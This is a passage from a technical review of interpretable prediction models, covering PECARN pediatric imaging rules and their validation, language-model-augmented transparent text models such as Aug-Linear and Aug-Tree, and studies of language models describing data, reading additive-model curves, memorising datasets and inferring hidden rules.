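The head rules show the same pattern, and PECARN did test them on held-out children. Together, its two rules caught 86 of 88 injured children (98%) and cleared 58% of the uninjured. G-FIGS cleared 14.7% at 96% sensitivity. One G-FIGS head model had 97.1% sensitivity and 58.9% specificity on its own training data, so it fit the data as well as the PECARN rules did but apparently performed worse on new children. Nasseri and colleagues write that G-FIGS outperforms state-of-the-art clinical decision instruments, but their results table compares it only with other tree-growing algorithms.

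### Prospective validation in 2024

The original rules then passed a much stronger test. *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children* (2024) reports on 7,542 children with abdominal injuries and 19,999 with minor head injuries, seen at six emergency departments in California and Texas between 2016 and 2021. Doctors recorded the criteria before seeing any scan results and decided for themselves whether to scan. The researchers followed up children who went home so that they could detect injuries even in those who had not been scanned.

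| Rule | Sensitivity: injured children caught | Negative predictive value: cleared children who were uninjured | Specificity: uninjured children cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 145 of 145 (100%) | 3,488 of 3,488 (100%) | 3,488 of 7,397 (47%) |
| Head, under two | 42 of 42 (100%) | 2,940 of 2,940 (100%) | 2,940 of 5,605 (52%) |
| Head, two and over | 168 of 170 (98.8%) | 6,015 of 6,017 (99.97%) | 6,015 of 14,182 (42%) |

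"Injured" here means having an injury serious enough to count as the study's main outcome. The two children the head rule missed stayed in hospital for observation, but neither needed neurosurgery.

The last two columns are easy to confuse because both count the uninjured children a rule cleared. Negative predictive value divides that count by all the cleared children, and specificity divides it by all the uninjured children. *Prediction strategies may reduce inappropriate CT scans for children and youth*, a summary from NICHD, the American institute that funded the study, mixes up the two when it describes the abdominal rule as correct for 100% of the 3,488 children without serious injuries. There were 7,397 such children, and the rule flagged more than half of them. The specificities in the table follow from NICHD's group totals, assuming the rule produced a result for every child.

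Negative predictive value can also make a rule look better than it is when few children need prompt treatment. A rule that cleared all 7,542 children with abdominal injuries would have a value of 98%, because only 145 of them needed such treatment. The sensitivity is therefore the more impressive result.

Sensitivity has held up better than specificity. For older children with head injuries, specificity was about 60% in the 2009 validation group and 42% in 2024. *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* cites a 2014 study of one American and one Italian department in which it was 48%. A hospital adopting the rule can expect it to miss very few serious injuries, but can't be sure how many children it will clear.

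Doctors already leave most low-risk children unscanned, so a specificity of about half does not mean that the rules would halve the number of scans. In the 2009 validation group, 24% of the scanned infants and 20% of the scanned older children met all the criteria for very low risk, so clearing these children could have prevented at most those shares of the scans. The 2024 study tested whether the rules classify children correctly, but did not measure whether using them leads to fewer scans.

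Hospitals had started using the head rules well before 2024. *Quality Improvement in Pediatric Head Trauma with PECARN Rules Implementation* (Atabaki, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) describes how a children's hospital in Washington built them into its computer system. *Validation of Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) rule in children* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) calls the rule commonly used, and doctors at the two Korean hospitals in that study applied it through software. James Holmes, one of the investigators, wants hospitals to adopt both the head and abdominal rules widely, according to UC Davis Health's *New study validates prediction rules for pediatric intra-abdominal and traumatic brain injuries*.

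### The neck rule, and the newer algorithms

PECARN also published a rule for neck injuries, in *PECARN prediction rule for cervical spine imaging of children* (Leonard, Harding and colleagues, 2024). The study included 22,430 children at 18 emergency departments, and 433 of the children (1.9%) had a neck injury. The researchers derived the rule at nine departments and validated it at the other nine.

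The rule has two levels. Severely reduced consciousness, abnormal airway, breathing or circulation, and signs of nerve damage such as numbness indicate a high risk. In the derivation group, 12.7% of children with at least one of these had a neck injury. Leonard and colleagues then used CART to find factors that indicate a smaller but still important risk: neck pain, tenderness along the middle of the neck, moderately altered mental status, and substantial injuries to the head or torso.

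At the nine validation departments, the rule had a sensitivity of 94.3% and a specificity of 60.4%, so it missed about one injured child in 18. This was a higher miss rate than the head and abdominal rules had in their 2024 validation. Leonard and colleagues estimate that an imaging procedure based on the rule would have reduced the share of children having CT scans from 17.2% to 6.9%, without increasing the number having ordinary X-rays.

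On the earlier neck data, G-FIGS had a specificity of 36.2% at 94% sensitivity, but this isn't comparable to the result in the new study. In the earlier dataset, 16.3% of the children were injured, more than eight times the share in the new study, so the mix of patients must have been very different. A direct comparison would require fitting G-FIGS to the new data, which none of these studies did.

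Whether a machine-learned rule has reached clinical use depends on what counts as machine learning. Recursive partitioning produced the abdominal rule, which passed prospective validation, and CART produced part of the neck rule. None of these studies reports prospective validation or clinical use of a G-FIGS model or of any rule that Kornblith and colleagues fitted in 2022. Tan and colleagues write that their models still "require external clinical validation before potential use".

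## 2022 to 2023: turning a language model's knowledge into word-and-phrase models

The PECARN rules use findings that a doctor records at the bedside. A film review or a nurse's note contains only words, so the traditional transparent model for text scores each word and short phrase and adds up the scores of those that appear. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, made such models more accurate by using a language model to set the scores.

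### Why counting phrases fails

Most three-word phrases are too rare for a counting model to learn from. In *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023) counted 39,597 different three-word phrases in 2,313 sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial news sentences labeled positive, negative or neutral. They found that 91% of the phrases occurred only once.

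If "profit fell sharply" occurs in a single negative sentence, phrase counts don't show whether this phrase or another one made the sentence negative. A model based on these counts also gives no score to "earnings dropped steeply," which means almost the same, if that phrase never occurred in training.

Longer phrases capture more meaning but are rarer. When Singh and colleagues allowed longer phrases, the accuracy of the counting models levelled off or fell. In two of their other collections, most three-word phrases occurred only once: 93% in the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and 89% in a set of tweets called Emotion. In SST2, a larger set of film reviews, only 13% did.

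### From embeddings to a dictionary

Singh and Gao (2022), in *Emb-GAM*, introduced a way to share information between similar phrases. A 2023 preprint called the method Aug-GAM, and the published paper renamed it Aug-Linear. It relies on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which turns a text into an embedding of 768 numbers. Fitting takes five steps:

1. Split each training text into single words and phrases of up to a chosen length, such as three words.
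2. Pass each word or phrase through BERT on its own and record its embedding.
3. Add up the embeddings of all the words and phrases in a text, position by position.
4. Fit one weight for each of the 768 positions, using logistic regression with a ridge penalty.
5. Multiply each phrase's embedding by the weights, add up the products, and store the result as the phrase's score.

The formula is

g(E[y]) = β + w · (φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + …)

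where φ(x₁) is the embedding of the first phrase, w is the list of weights, β is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching positions and adding the products.

For example, suppose each embedding had only two numbers, "great cast" was (2, 1), "dull plot" was (−1, 3), and the weights were 0.5 and −0.4. The score of "great cast" is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the score of "dull plot" is −1 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = −1.7. A review with both phrases gets −1.1. During fitting, the program adds the embeddings first, which gives (1, 4), and then applies the weights to get 1 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.4 = −1.1. The two results always agree because multiplying a sum by a weight is the same as multiplying each part and then adding. The dictionary of scores therefore reproduces the fitted model exactly, and a program can use it without BERT.

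This works only because BERT reads each phrase separately. Buckmann and Hill (2024), in *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable “tens-of-shot” classifiers*, used a similar regression on a language model's embeddings of whole sentences. Their regression matched or beat GPT-4 on most of 17 tasks. But an embedding of a whole sentence mixes its words together, so they needed a separate method to estimate each word's contribution.

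In Aug-Linear, a phrase has the same score in every text, but a reader still has to account for the scores of the words within it. In one model fitted to SST2, "not" and "bad" both have negative scores and "not bad" has a positive one. The model adds all three scores when a review contains "not bad", so someone who looks up only the phrase will overestimate how positive the prediction is.

Fitting 768 weights needs far less data than fitting tens of thousands of separate scores. Also, if "fell sharply" and "dropped steeply" have similar embeddings, they get similar scores, even if only one of them was in the training data.

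Singh and colleagues tested this by fitting a model to the single words and two-word phrases in SST2 and computing scores for three-word phrases such as "not very amusing". They compared these scores with people's ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.49 for a counting model fitted directly to three-word phrases. The phrases were new to the regression, but BERT may have encountered them earlier, when it was trained on the same collection.

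### Accuracy on four collections

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on held-out texts.

| Model | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes | SST2 | Emotion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts | 85.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 | 83.0 |
| Aug-Linear, single words only | 86.4 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 83.0 |
| Aug-Linear, ordinary BERT | 84.1 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 67.1 | 78.0 |
| Aug-Linear, fine-tuned BERT | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 | 87.7 |
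| Fine-tuned BERT alone | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 92.9 |

Fine-tuning means training a language model further on labelled examples of the task. With a fine-tuned BERT, Aug-Linear beat phrase counts by four to eight points on three collections. It gained only half a point on the tweets, probably because single words such as "miserable" already reveal most of the emotion. When limited to single words, Aug-Linear was no better than phrase counts on average, so the improvement comes from phrases.

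The gain also depends heavily on fine-tuning. With a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned, Aug-Linear was five points worse than phrase counts on average. Much of the dictionary's content therefore comes from what an opaque model had already learned about the task. In this respect Aug-Linear is somewhat like a surrogate, although its regression learns from the true labels rather than from BERT's predictions.

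The financial result shows the largest gain but is the least certain. Singh and Gao used versions of BERT that others had fine-tuned and posted online. The financial news version may have been trained on sentences that later served as test cases, which would inflate both the 92.8% and 98.0% figures. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) warns of the same problem with two other finance models. The 2023 preprint reports that with embeddings from a different finance model, Aug-Linear's accuracy on this collection was only 77.8%, below that of phrase counts.

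The published paper is also unclear about how many classes Aug-Linear handled in the financial and tweet collections. It reports only two opposite classes, such as sadness and joy, but its accuracies are identical to those in *Emb-GAM*, which lists three classes for the financial sentences and six for the tweets. The figures therefore probably cover all the classes.

Singh and colleagues suggest that losing 4 to 6 points of accuracy compared with BERT may be reasonable where people need a transparent or very fast model. On average, Aug-Linear was wrong 12.3% of the time and BERT 7.1%, so the transparent model made about 70% more errors. The extra errors might be acceptable when sorting film reviews but would be a serious problem in a hospital.

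### The comparison with GPT-3 and GPT-J

The paper also reports that Aug-Linear beat much larger language models. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, averaged 64.5%, and GPT-J, with six billion, averaged 40.9%. Neither had trained on the four collections. They received only a written instruction, while Aug-Linear trained on thousands of labelled examples.

GPT-3 was slightly better than Aug-Linear on both sets of film reviews (82.7% and 90.5%). Its average was low because it scored 39.6% on financial news and 45.1% on tweets. Answering "neutral" to every financial sentence would have scored about 62%, so the 39.6% probably reflects problems with the prompts or the labels more than an inability to interpret the news.

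Later models did much better with instructions alone. In tests from late 2023, Buckmann and Hill found that GPT-4 was 82% accurate on financial sentences, 92% on film reviews and 79% on tweets sorted into four emotions. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* reports that Qwen 2.5, a general-purpose model, scored 92.1% on financial sentences whose labels all the annotators agreed on, about the same as a finance model.

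These figures can't be ranked against Aug-Linear's because they come from different selections of texts. The prompt also affects scores a lot. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) lists published results on the Financial PhraseBank of 0.96 for GPT-4 and 0.84 for the newer GPT-4o, where 1 is perfect.

Small language models still struggle without labelled examples. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested models on 22 datasets, including three of the four used for Aug-Linear. The best ordinary language model with 4 to 12 billion parameters averaged 0.67 on the same scale, though some datasets had more than 50 classes.

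Aug-Linear's wins over GPT-3 and GPT-J are therefore weak evidence of how it compares with current models. The comparison with fine-tuned BERT is more useful because both methods learned from labelled examples of the task.

### Sending uncertain cases to BERT

An organisation can use different models for different texts. Singh and colleagues tried a cascade in which Aug-Linear classifies each text first. If the probability it assigns to the most likely class is above a threshold, the cascade keeps that prediction. Otherwise, fine-tuned BERT classifies the text.

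With the threshold set so that Aug-Linear handled half the texts, average accuracy was 0.53 percentage points lower than with BERT alone. Sending a random half to Aug-Linear would have lowered expected accuracy by about 2.6 points, half the gap between the two models. The cascade does better because Aug-Linear's probabilities indicate fairly well which texts it will get wrong. There is little reason to use the opaque model where the two are almost equally accurate.

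The cascade saves a lot of computing, but it helps less with transparency, because the difficult texts go to BERT and those are often the ones where people most want to see the reasoning. A hospital, for example, would get a full calculation only for the obvious cases. It could send the doubtful ones to a doctor instead of BERT, but Singh and colleagues didn't test this. An organisation would also need to check the threshold on its own texts, because a model can assign high confidence to wrong predictions on texts unlike its training data.

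### Trees that test for groups of phrases

The same researchers developed Aug-Tree, the decision tree whose splits test for a list of similar phrases instead of a single phrase. For each split, CART chooses the first phrase, GPT-3 suggests up to 100 more, and the program tries adding them to the list one at a time.

Suppose that five of ten film reviews are negative, and that "bad" appears in two of the negative ones and in no positive ones. With negative coded as 1 and positive as 0, splitting on "bad" reduces the squared error from 2.5 to 1.88. GPT-3 suggests "poor", which appears in a third negative review. A split on "bad or poor" reduces the error to 1.43, so the program keeps "poor". It then tries "nasty", which appears only in a positive review of a thriller. The error would rise to 2.08, so the program drops "nasty".

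According to the 2023 preprint, each split had about 83 different suggested phrases after duplicates were removed, and on average only 0.8 of them passed the test against the data. Singh and colleagues say that Aug-Tree can also use phrases that are absent from the training texts. Such a phrase leaves the error unchanged, so the stated rule would keep it. But so few phrases passed that the program seems to have dropped most of this kind, which limits how much of GPT-3's vocabulary reaches the finished tree.

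The phrases the program keeps are usually sensible. For "fell", it kept "slipped", "slumped" and "plunged". Three doctoral students rated how well the added phrases matched the originals. The averages for the four collections were between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for random pairings. A reader can also spot doubtful additions, such as "widened" for "increased", since news that a company's losses have widened is bad.

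The trees are easy to read but predict poorly. The preprint gives these AUCs for single trees on two-class versions of the tasks.

| Tree | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes | SST2 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.775 | 0.599 | 0.636 | 0.574 |
| Aug-Tree | 0.825 | 0.622 | 0.673 | 0.680 |

Aug-Tree beat CART on every collection, but its accuracy on SST2 was 57.1%, only slightly better than giving every review the same answer. Aug-Linear, which uses every word, reached 86.9%. A small tree tests for only a few phrases, and most film reviews contain none of them. Averaging many augmented trees gave more reliable gains, but the result is no longer a short model. Kumar and colleagues later got good results on text from short rules that a language model wrote directly.

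### Predicting brain activity

Singh and colleagues also applied both methods to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of a person listening to stories. The scans recorded brain activity in 95,556 small regions, called voxels, about every two seconds. A separate model for each voxel predicted its activity from 20 words the person had heard shortly before, leaving out the four most recent because the fMRI signal lags behind the speech. The researchers fitted the models to 9,461 time points and tested them on 291 from a new story.

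Aug-Linear's predictions had an average correlation of 0.062 with the measured activity, compared with 0.053 for predictions from BERT's embedding of the whole passage. Both are close to zero because words predict very little of the activity in most of the brain. In the best-predicted 1% of voxels, the correlation was 0.586 for Aug-Linear and 0.524 for BERT. BERT was not a strong baseline there, because an older model based on single words did slightly better, at 0.529.

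In the voxel that Aug-Linear predicted best, with a correlation of 0.76, phrases such as "are you sure" and "wow I never" had the highest scores. This suggests that the voxel responds to questioning or disbelief. But the researchers chose it from 95,556 voxels in one person and interpreted the phrases afterwards. They propose testing such interpretations by playing new phrases to people in the scanner. Aug-Tree predicted two other voxels better than Aug-Linear did. These seemed to respond when "says" occurred together with "me" or "you". Aug-Linear adds up scores for separate phrases, so it can miss this combination if the words are far apart.

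Aug-Linear did best here with phrases of up to ten words. Hardly any ten-word phrase from the training stories would appear in a new story, so BERT still needs to compute the scores at prediction time. Benara and colleagues later replaced the phrases with yes/no questions in their own brain-imaging models.

### What a reader can check

A 20-word sentence contains 20 words, 19 two-word phrases and 18 three-word phrases. A reader can look up the scores of these 57 words and phrases and add them to reproduce Aug-Linear's calculation exactly. If a score looks wrong, the reader can change it and know precisely how every future prediction will change.

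Checking the whole model is harder. For the financial sentences, a dictionary of phrases up to three words long has about 75,000 entries, which is more than 1,000 times smaller than BERT but still too many to read in full. Dropping phrases that occur only once shrinks it about tenfold. Sorting the entries by the size of their weights would probably expose a fault like the large weight that Feng and colleagues' first head-injury model gave to "brain bleed", but a small error in the weight of a rare phrase could easily go unnoticed.

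The dictionary also doesn't show why a phrase has its score. In a counting model, a word's score comes from the labels of the training texts that contain it. In Aug-Linear, it also depends on the word's embedding, which reflects the text the language model was trained on.

ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a 2017 tutorial, shows the danger with an older kind of word embedding. It fits a logistic regression to the embeddings of a list of positive and negative words, such as "easygoing" and "unpopular". The model classifies 95% of held-out words correctly. But it gives "My name is Emily" a score of 2.2 and "My name is Shaniqua" a score of −0.5, and it rates "Let's go get Italian food" well above the same sentence with "Mexican". The training list was meant to include only words that express an opinion, so these differences come from associations in the embeddings.

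Sweeney and Najafian turned this kind of test into a measurement in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*. They fitted the same sort of regression and computed how unevenly it assigned negative sentiment to words for national origins, where zero means perfectly even. The result was 0.62 with one widely used set of embeddings and 0.01 with a set built to be less biased. The regression and the training words were the same, so the difference came from the embeddings.

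Aug-Linear computes its scores in the same way, so it could pick up similar associations from BERT. An auditor can easily find them by looking up names and nationalities in the model's dictionary, and can then set the scores for those phrases to zero. This works only for phrases in the dictionary. If the organisation keeps BERT to score new phrases as they arrive, the model can score a name that no auditor has looked up.

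## 2022 to 2026: language models that describe data and read transparent models

Even an exact dictionary of 75,000 scored phrases can leave a reader unsure what pattern it represents. From 2022, researchers also asked language models to describe patterns in words, at first from raw data and later from the curves of additive models.

### Searching for a sentence that explains the data

Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *iPrompt*, started from pairs of inputs and outputs, such as "2 5" with 7 and "3 1" with 4. They wanted a short instruction that explains the pairs, such as "Add the inputs". Their method, interpretable autoprompting, repeats three steps:

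1. The language model reads some of the pairs, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "To compute the output from the input," and completes it in several ways. It might write "Combine the numbers", "Return the output" and "Sum in order".
2. A program combines each candidate with each input and records how probable the language model finds the correct output. It keeps the candidates with the highest totals.
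3. The program cuts these off at a random point, leaving "Sum" for example, and the language model writes new endings, such as "Sum the numbers".

The scoring step works only if an accurate description helps the language model predict the outputs. This was true of GPT-J and GPT-3, which did simple arithmetic tasks correctly only when the instruction named the right operation. Smaller models failed regardless of the instruction.

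The researchers tested the method with GPT-J on tasks with known answers. The table shows how often the top-ranked description was correct. AutoPrompt, an older method, swaps single words to improve the score but doesn't keep the text readable.

| Tasks | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | Language model's first answers, without scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60% | 13% | 3% |
| Language tasks, Allen NLI collection | 37% | 7% | 1% |
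| Language tasks, instruction induction collection | 28% | 8% | 1% |

A description counted as correct if it contained a keyword, which is a lenient standard. For addition, "Create a function named 'sum" counted. The method also can't describe a task that the language model can't do, which limited GPT-J on many of the language tasks.

Most of the success came from scoring and repetition. On arithmetic, the full method had a recovery score of 0.56, where 1 means the correct description always ranks first. The score was 0.08 without repetition and 0.07 when the program gave the language model solved examples during scoring, probably because the model could then copy the pattern from the examples, so the wording of the candidate description hardly mattered.

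However, a prompt that scores well doesn't always describe the data. On the financial news sentences, GPT-3's accuracy was 57.2% with prompts found by iPrompt and 39.6% with prompts written by people. One prompt iPrompt found for these sentences was "The result was due to:", which doesn't describe the news.

Singh and colleagues also tried scientific data, using a language model trained on scientific text. For each of 12 biological targets, they gave it the names of 100 compounds that are toxic to the target and 100 that are not. The top description mentioned toxicity in 67% of runs and in no control runs with blank data. When they gave it the raw sequences of two groups of proteins, a correct keyword appeared among the top five descriptions in only 25% of runs on one dataset and 17% on another, compared with 5% for the control.

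The iPrompt paper cites related work, also from 2022, in which Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to describe the difference between two sets of texts. iPrompt needs no such training, but it has to search again for every dataset. Both methods produce a hypothesis in words. Predicting from that hypothesis still requires a language model, so the prediction is not transparent even though the hypothesis is readable.

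### Handing over one curve at a time

GPT-4 could not make sense of large tables directly, such as one with thousands of patients. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) therefore first found the patterns with an explainable boosting machine, the additive model built from thousands of tiny trees, and then gave GPT-4 the model's curves as text. Their free software for this is called TalkToEBM.

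Each curve is a series of flat steps, so a list of intervals and values reproduces it exactly. In a model of pneumonia deaths, the list for age starts with −0.467 for patients aged 18 to 50.5 (95% confidence interval −0.727 to −0.207) and ends with 0.503 for patients over 88.5. GPT-4 reads a general introduction to the task and one list, then describes the curve, answers questions about it and summarizes it in at most seven sentences. After doing this for every feature, it reads all the summaries and a measure of each feature's importance, then describes the whole model.

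The complete pneumonia model takes up 43,592 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, but GPT-4 could read at most about 32,000 at once. The longest single curve takes up only 2,345. GPT-4 can interpret the curves separately because the model is additive. A given age adds the same amount to the total whatever the patient's blood pressure, so a correct summary of the age curve stays correct when GPT-4 reads the other curves. A single tree from a boosted forest can't be interpreted separately in this way, because hundreds of other trees may use the same feature.

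The length limit matters less now. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, says that leading models can take in around a million tokens but use information buried in a long text less reliably. Reading one curve at a time may therefore still help.

### How well GPT-4 read the curves

*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, a 2024 paper by four of the same researchers, measured the basic skills on 31 curves from six datasets.

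| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the curve's value at a given point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also wrongly described nine of 50 other curves as only rising or only falling, though most of them nearly were. A few lines of ordinary code would do all of these tasks correctly. The scores therefore show that GPT-4 could follow a curve, but they don't justify using it to read values.

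GPT-4 can read a value from a model correctly and still give a wrong answer. When Lengerich and colleagues asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old patient, it found the right value, 0.29, and converted it from log odds to a 57.2% risk of death. The researchers call this correct, but 0.29 is only what age adds to the total, and the answer leaves out the model's constant. In the 2015 additive model of the same data, the total starts near −2.2. Adding 0.29 gives −1.91, a risk of about 13%, so GPT-4's figure is more than four times as high.

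*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* altered some of the curves to test whether GPT-4 was describing them or repeating what it had learned in training. In a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic, the researchers swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 reported that being male raised the chance of survival, and called the result counterintuitive. The researchers also turned every curve upside down in a model that recognises a species of iris from its petals and sepals. GPT-4's description again matched the altered curves, but the published excerpt contains no warning that the flower it describes is the opposite of the real one.

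### Surprises in the pneumonia model

Background knowledge is what a language model can add to a curve, since a program that finds a dip in risk can't tell whether a doctor would expect it. Lengerich and colleagues told GPT-4 to look for anything abnormal and then to rank the surprises across the whole model. It listed six features:

- Heart rate: the risk falls for patients with 170 to 200 beats per minute, although a very fast heartbeat is usually a bad sign.
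- Creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function: the risk falls above a level of about 5 and again above 10.4, although high levels usually mean worse health.
- Sodium: the risk drops sharply at very high levels.
- Albumin, a blood protein: the curve includes negative levels, which are impossible, and the risk at first rises with the level.
- Percentage bands, a blood-cell measure: the risk jumps between 42 and 62.
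- Systolic blood pressure: the risk falls as pressure rises.

For creatinine, GPT-4 suggested that too few patients may have such high levels, or that those patients receive more aggressive care. Doctors had given the second kind of explanation for the low risk of asthmatics. A clinician rated the creatinine answer accurate and potentially useful.

The other items are less convincing. GPT-4 flagged the blood-pressure curve as surprising because high pressure is usually a health risk. In a patient with pneumonia, though, low pressure is a danger sign, so a doctor would expect the curve. Lengerich and colleagues point out that the comment on albumin is ambiguous and could refer to missing values recorded as zero, to a jump at 1.5, or to a gradual rise after that. Only the missing values would clearly call for a correction to the data. The list also leaves out asthma, the best-known fault in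 the 2015 model, so a doctor who checked only the flagged curves could have missed it.

GPT-4's published suggestions for repairs are to validate the data, look for hidden causes and consult clinicians. None of them includes a new shape for a curve, and neither paper tests a repaired model.

The evidence that GPT-4 can find surprises is therefore only a demonstration, in which one clinician rated one answer. Nobody counted how many flagged surprises were real or how many real faults GPT-4 missed. A later test on opaque clinical models, in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gives a rough idea of the likely hit rate. About one in nine of the "unexpected relationships" that a newer language model reported held up in later patients, twice the rate of random pairs. That is useful for deciding what to check, but far too low for editing a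 model without checking.

### Stories without data

Language models can invent plausible surprises about a predictive model they haven't been shown. Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for the surprises in a pneumonia model without giving it a model, and it made up five, with affected ranges and explanations, including a lower death rate among current smokers. GPT-4 replied to the same request that it had no graphs to look at, and offered general advice.

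This fluency is also a problem when the curve is real. A curve can dip by chance where there are few patients, and "these patients received more aggressive care" explains a chance dip as well as a true one. GPT-4 did mention the wide confidence intervals for creatinine and heart rate. An analyst can go further by refitting the model to different samples of patients, or to patients from a later year, and discarding any unexpected pattern that disappears.

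Language models can also give misleading answers about a dataset when they have memorized it during training. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models had memorized well-known tables. One test showed a model several consecutive rows from a random place in the file and asked for the next row, word for word. Another hid one unusual value in a row and asked for it. Only a model that has seen the file can consistently answer correctly. GPT-4 had memorized essentially all of the Titanic, iris, wine and diabetes datasets, and at least the opening rows of a dataset on Californian housing.

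Four of those five datasets are among the six in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*. Memorized rows don't contain the values of a fitted curve, so they probably didn't help much with reading points off one, though they could easily help with explaining why a curve rises. The pneumonia data have never been public, but GPT-4 may have read about their faults in published papers.

Memorization can greatly inflate results. GPT-4 predicted the next day's NASDAQ index with a typical error of 0.07% for 2020, a year its training data covered. For 2022, which came after its training data, the error was 1.30%, slightly worse than the 1.20% from simply repeating the previous day's value. Small changes to digits and formatting lowered accuracy by an average of six percentage points on the memorized tables but made no difference on tables the models had not seen.

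Bordt and colleagues also removed the column names and rescaled the numbers in the unfamiliar tables. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still predicted better than chance, but did worse as the number of columns grew. The models' success on unfamiliar tables therefore came mostly from knowing what the columns meant. This supports TalkToEBM's design, in which a statistical algorithm fits the curves and the language model only comments on them.

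### Several explanations for the same data

Even an accurate explanation of a good model describes only that model. Rudin had argued that many different models can predict almost equally well, and their explanations may differ. Li illustrates this with 10,000 artificial credit scores computed from a simple formula, in which late payments move the score by 24 points on average and credit utilization by 25. Li fitted five opaque models, all with low error, and explained them with SHAP. It ranked utilization above late payments for three models, which matches the formula, and below them for the other two. The disagreement is small, since SHAP correctly ranked the other two features first and second for all five models, but an applicant who asked for the third most important reason would get different answers depending on the model.

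Li collects many explanations and keeps what they have in common. One language model writes rules from labelled examples with a random 20% of the features hidden. A second predicts new cases from the rules, and a third rewrites the rules after seeing the errors. Li repeats this with 50 differently worded starting instructions, breaks the resulting explanations into single statements, and keeps the statements that appear in more than half of the explanations.

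The task was to predict whether users of a Chinese live-streaming platform would click on a stream. The first explanation sounded sensible. It linked clicks to expensive phones and was 66.8% accurate. After seeing the explanation's wrong predictions, the language model replaced the phone requirement with users' past clicking and viewing, and accuracy rose to 74.7%.

| Method | Accuracy on the click data |
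|---|---|
| Language model, no explanation or training | 65.0% |
| Trained with an irrelevant explanation of the same length | 71.1% |
| Logistic regression | 74.8% |
| One explanation | 75.5% |
| Best specialised opaque model | 76.1% |
| Fifty explanations combined | 77.1% |

Half of the improvement from 65.0% to 77.1% also appeared with an irrelevant explanation, so that half came from the training procedure. The other six points are good evidence that the content of the rules matters. Combining 50 explanations improved on a single explanation by only 1.6 points.

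A majority vote removes chance results from a single run, but not a fault in the data, such as the misleading asthma pattern, because every explanation comes from the same records. Li makes no claim about causes. The rules are readable, but a language model still applies them. A plain weighted sum came within 2.3 points of the full system.

### Working out a hidden rule by asking

When several explanations fit the data, deciding between them takes new evidence. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, studied whether language models can seek it out. They built three kinds of hidden system:

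- 100 small programs that turn a list of numbers into an output, for example by returning the third number.
- 46 rules for strings of letters, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs.
- Formulas for a shopper's preferences, where each observation shows which of two baskets the shopper prefers and the task is to recover the formula's weights and exponent.

The researchers first gave GPT-4o between two and 100 random examples and asked it to state the rule. For comparison, they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of possible rules and raises the probability of those that fit each new example. On the programs and letter strings, GPT-4o did better with very few examples, probably because of its background knowledge. But it stopped improving after about ten examples, while Bayesian inference continued to improve. The comparison somewhat favours Bayesian inference,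 because the researchers made sure that the true rule was among the possible rules it started with.

Two people then examined 20 bad failures of each kind and found two main patterns. In one, overcomplicating, GPT-4o adds something the data don't support. For a program that returns the third number in a list, it answered that the program sorts the list and returns the third smallest. The first example, 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51, contradicts this, because the output was 5 and the third smallest number is 51. This pattern accounted for 17 of the 20 failures on programs.

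Overlooking occurs when GPT-4o gives a vague or generic answer without using the data. For strings that repeat the same sequence exactly three times, it described "repeated patterns" of varying length. For one preference formula, its output described testing various combinations but gave weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 instead of the true 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. Overlooking explained 16 of the 20 failures on formulas, while the letter strings produced a mixture of both types of failure.

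Results improved when GPT-4o could choose its own queries, though it still fell short of Bayesian inference. It started with ten random examples and had up to 50 turns to try an input or test a guess. In one case the hidden rule was equal numbers of As and Bs followed by twice as many Cs. GPT-4o first guessed that the numbers of As and Bs could vary, tried strings that broke the true rule, and corrected its guess when the system rejected them. It did best on programs and letter strings when it analysed earlier results before choosing the next query.

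Geng and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the record of its queries and answers as examples, without the reasoning that had produced them. It did worse than when it had chosen the queries itself. Another language model, Llama 3.3, did little or no better with GPT-4o's record than with random examples, but it did better with its own queries. Much of the benefit therefore came from testing a guess that the model had just made. The exception was a board game with hidden winning conditions, where choosing queries didn't help, perhaps because each query required GPT-4o to set up a position, choose a move and predict the result.

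Studies from 2026 with stronger models suggest the same. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) asked 12 language models to discover hidden rules by proposing examples and learning whether they fit. Models trained to reason at length generally did better, but none came close to the best possible performance. The most successful models tried examples meant to disprove their own guesses. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) reports that even GPT-6 Astra, working alone, failed on the hardest of a set of simulated physics tasks, but that such models came close to 100% success with a system for running experiments and reusing the findings.

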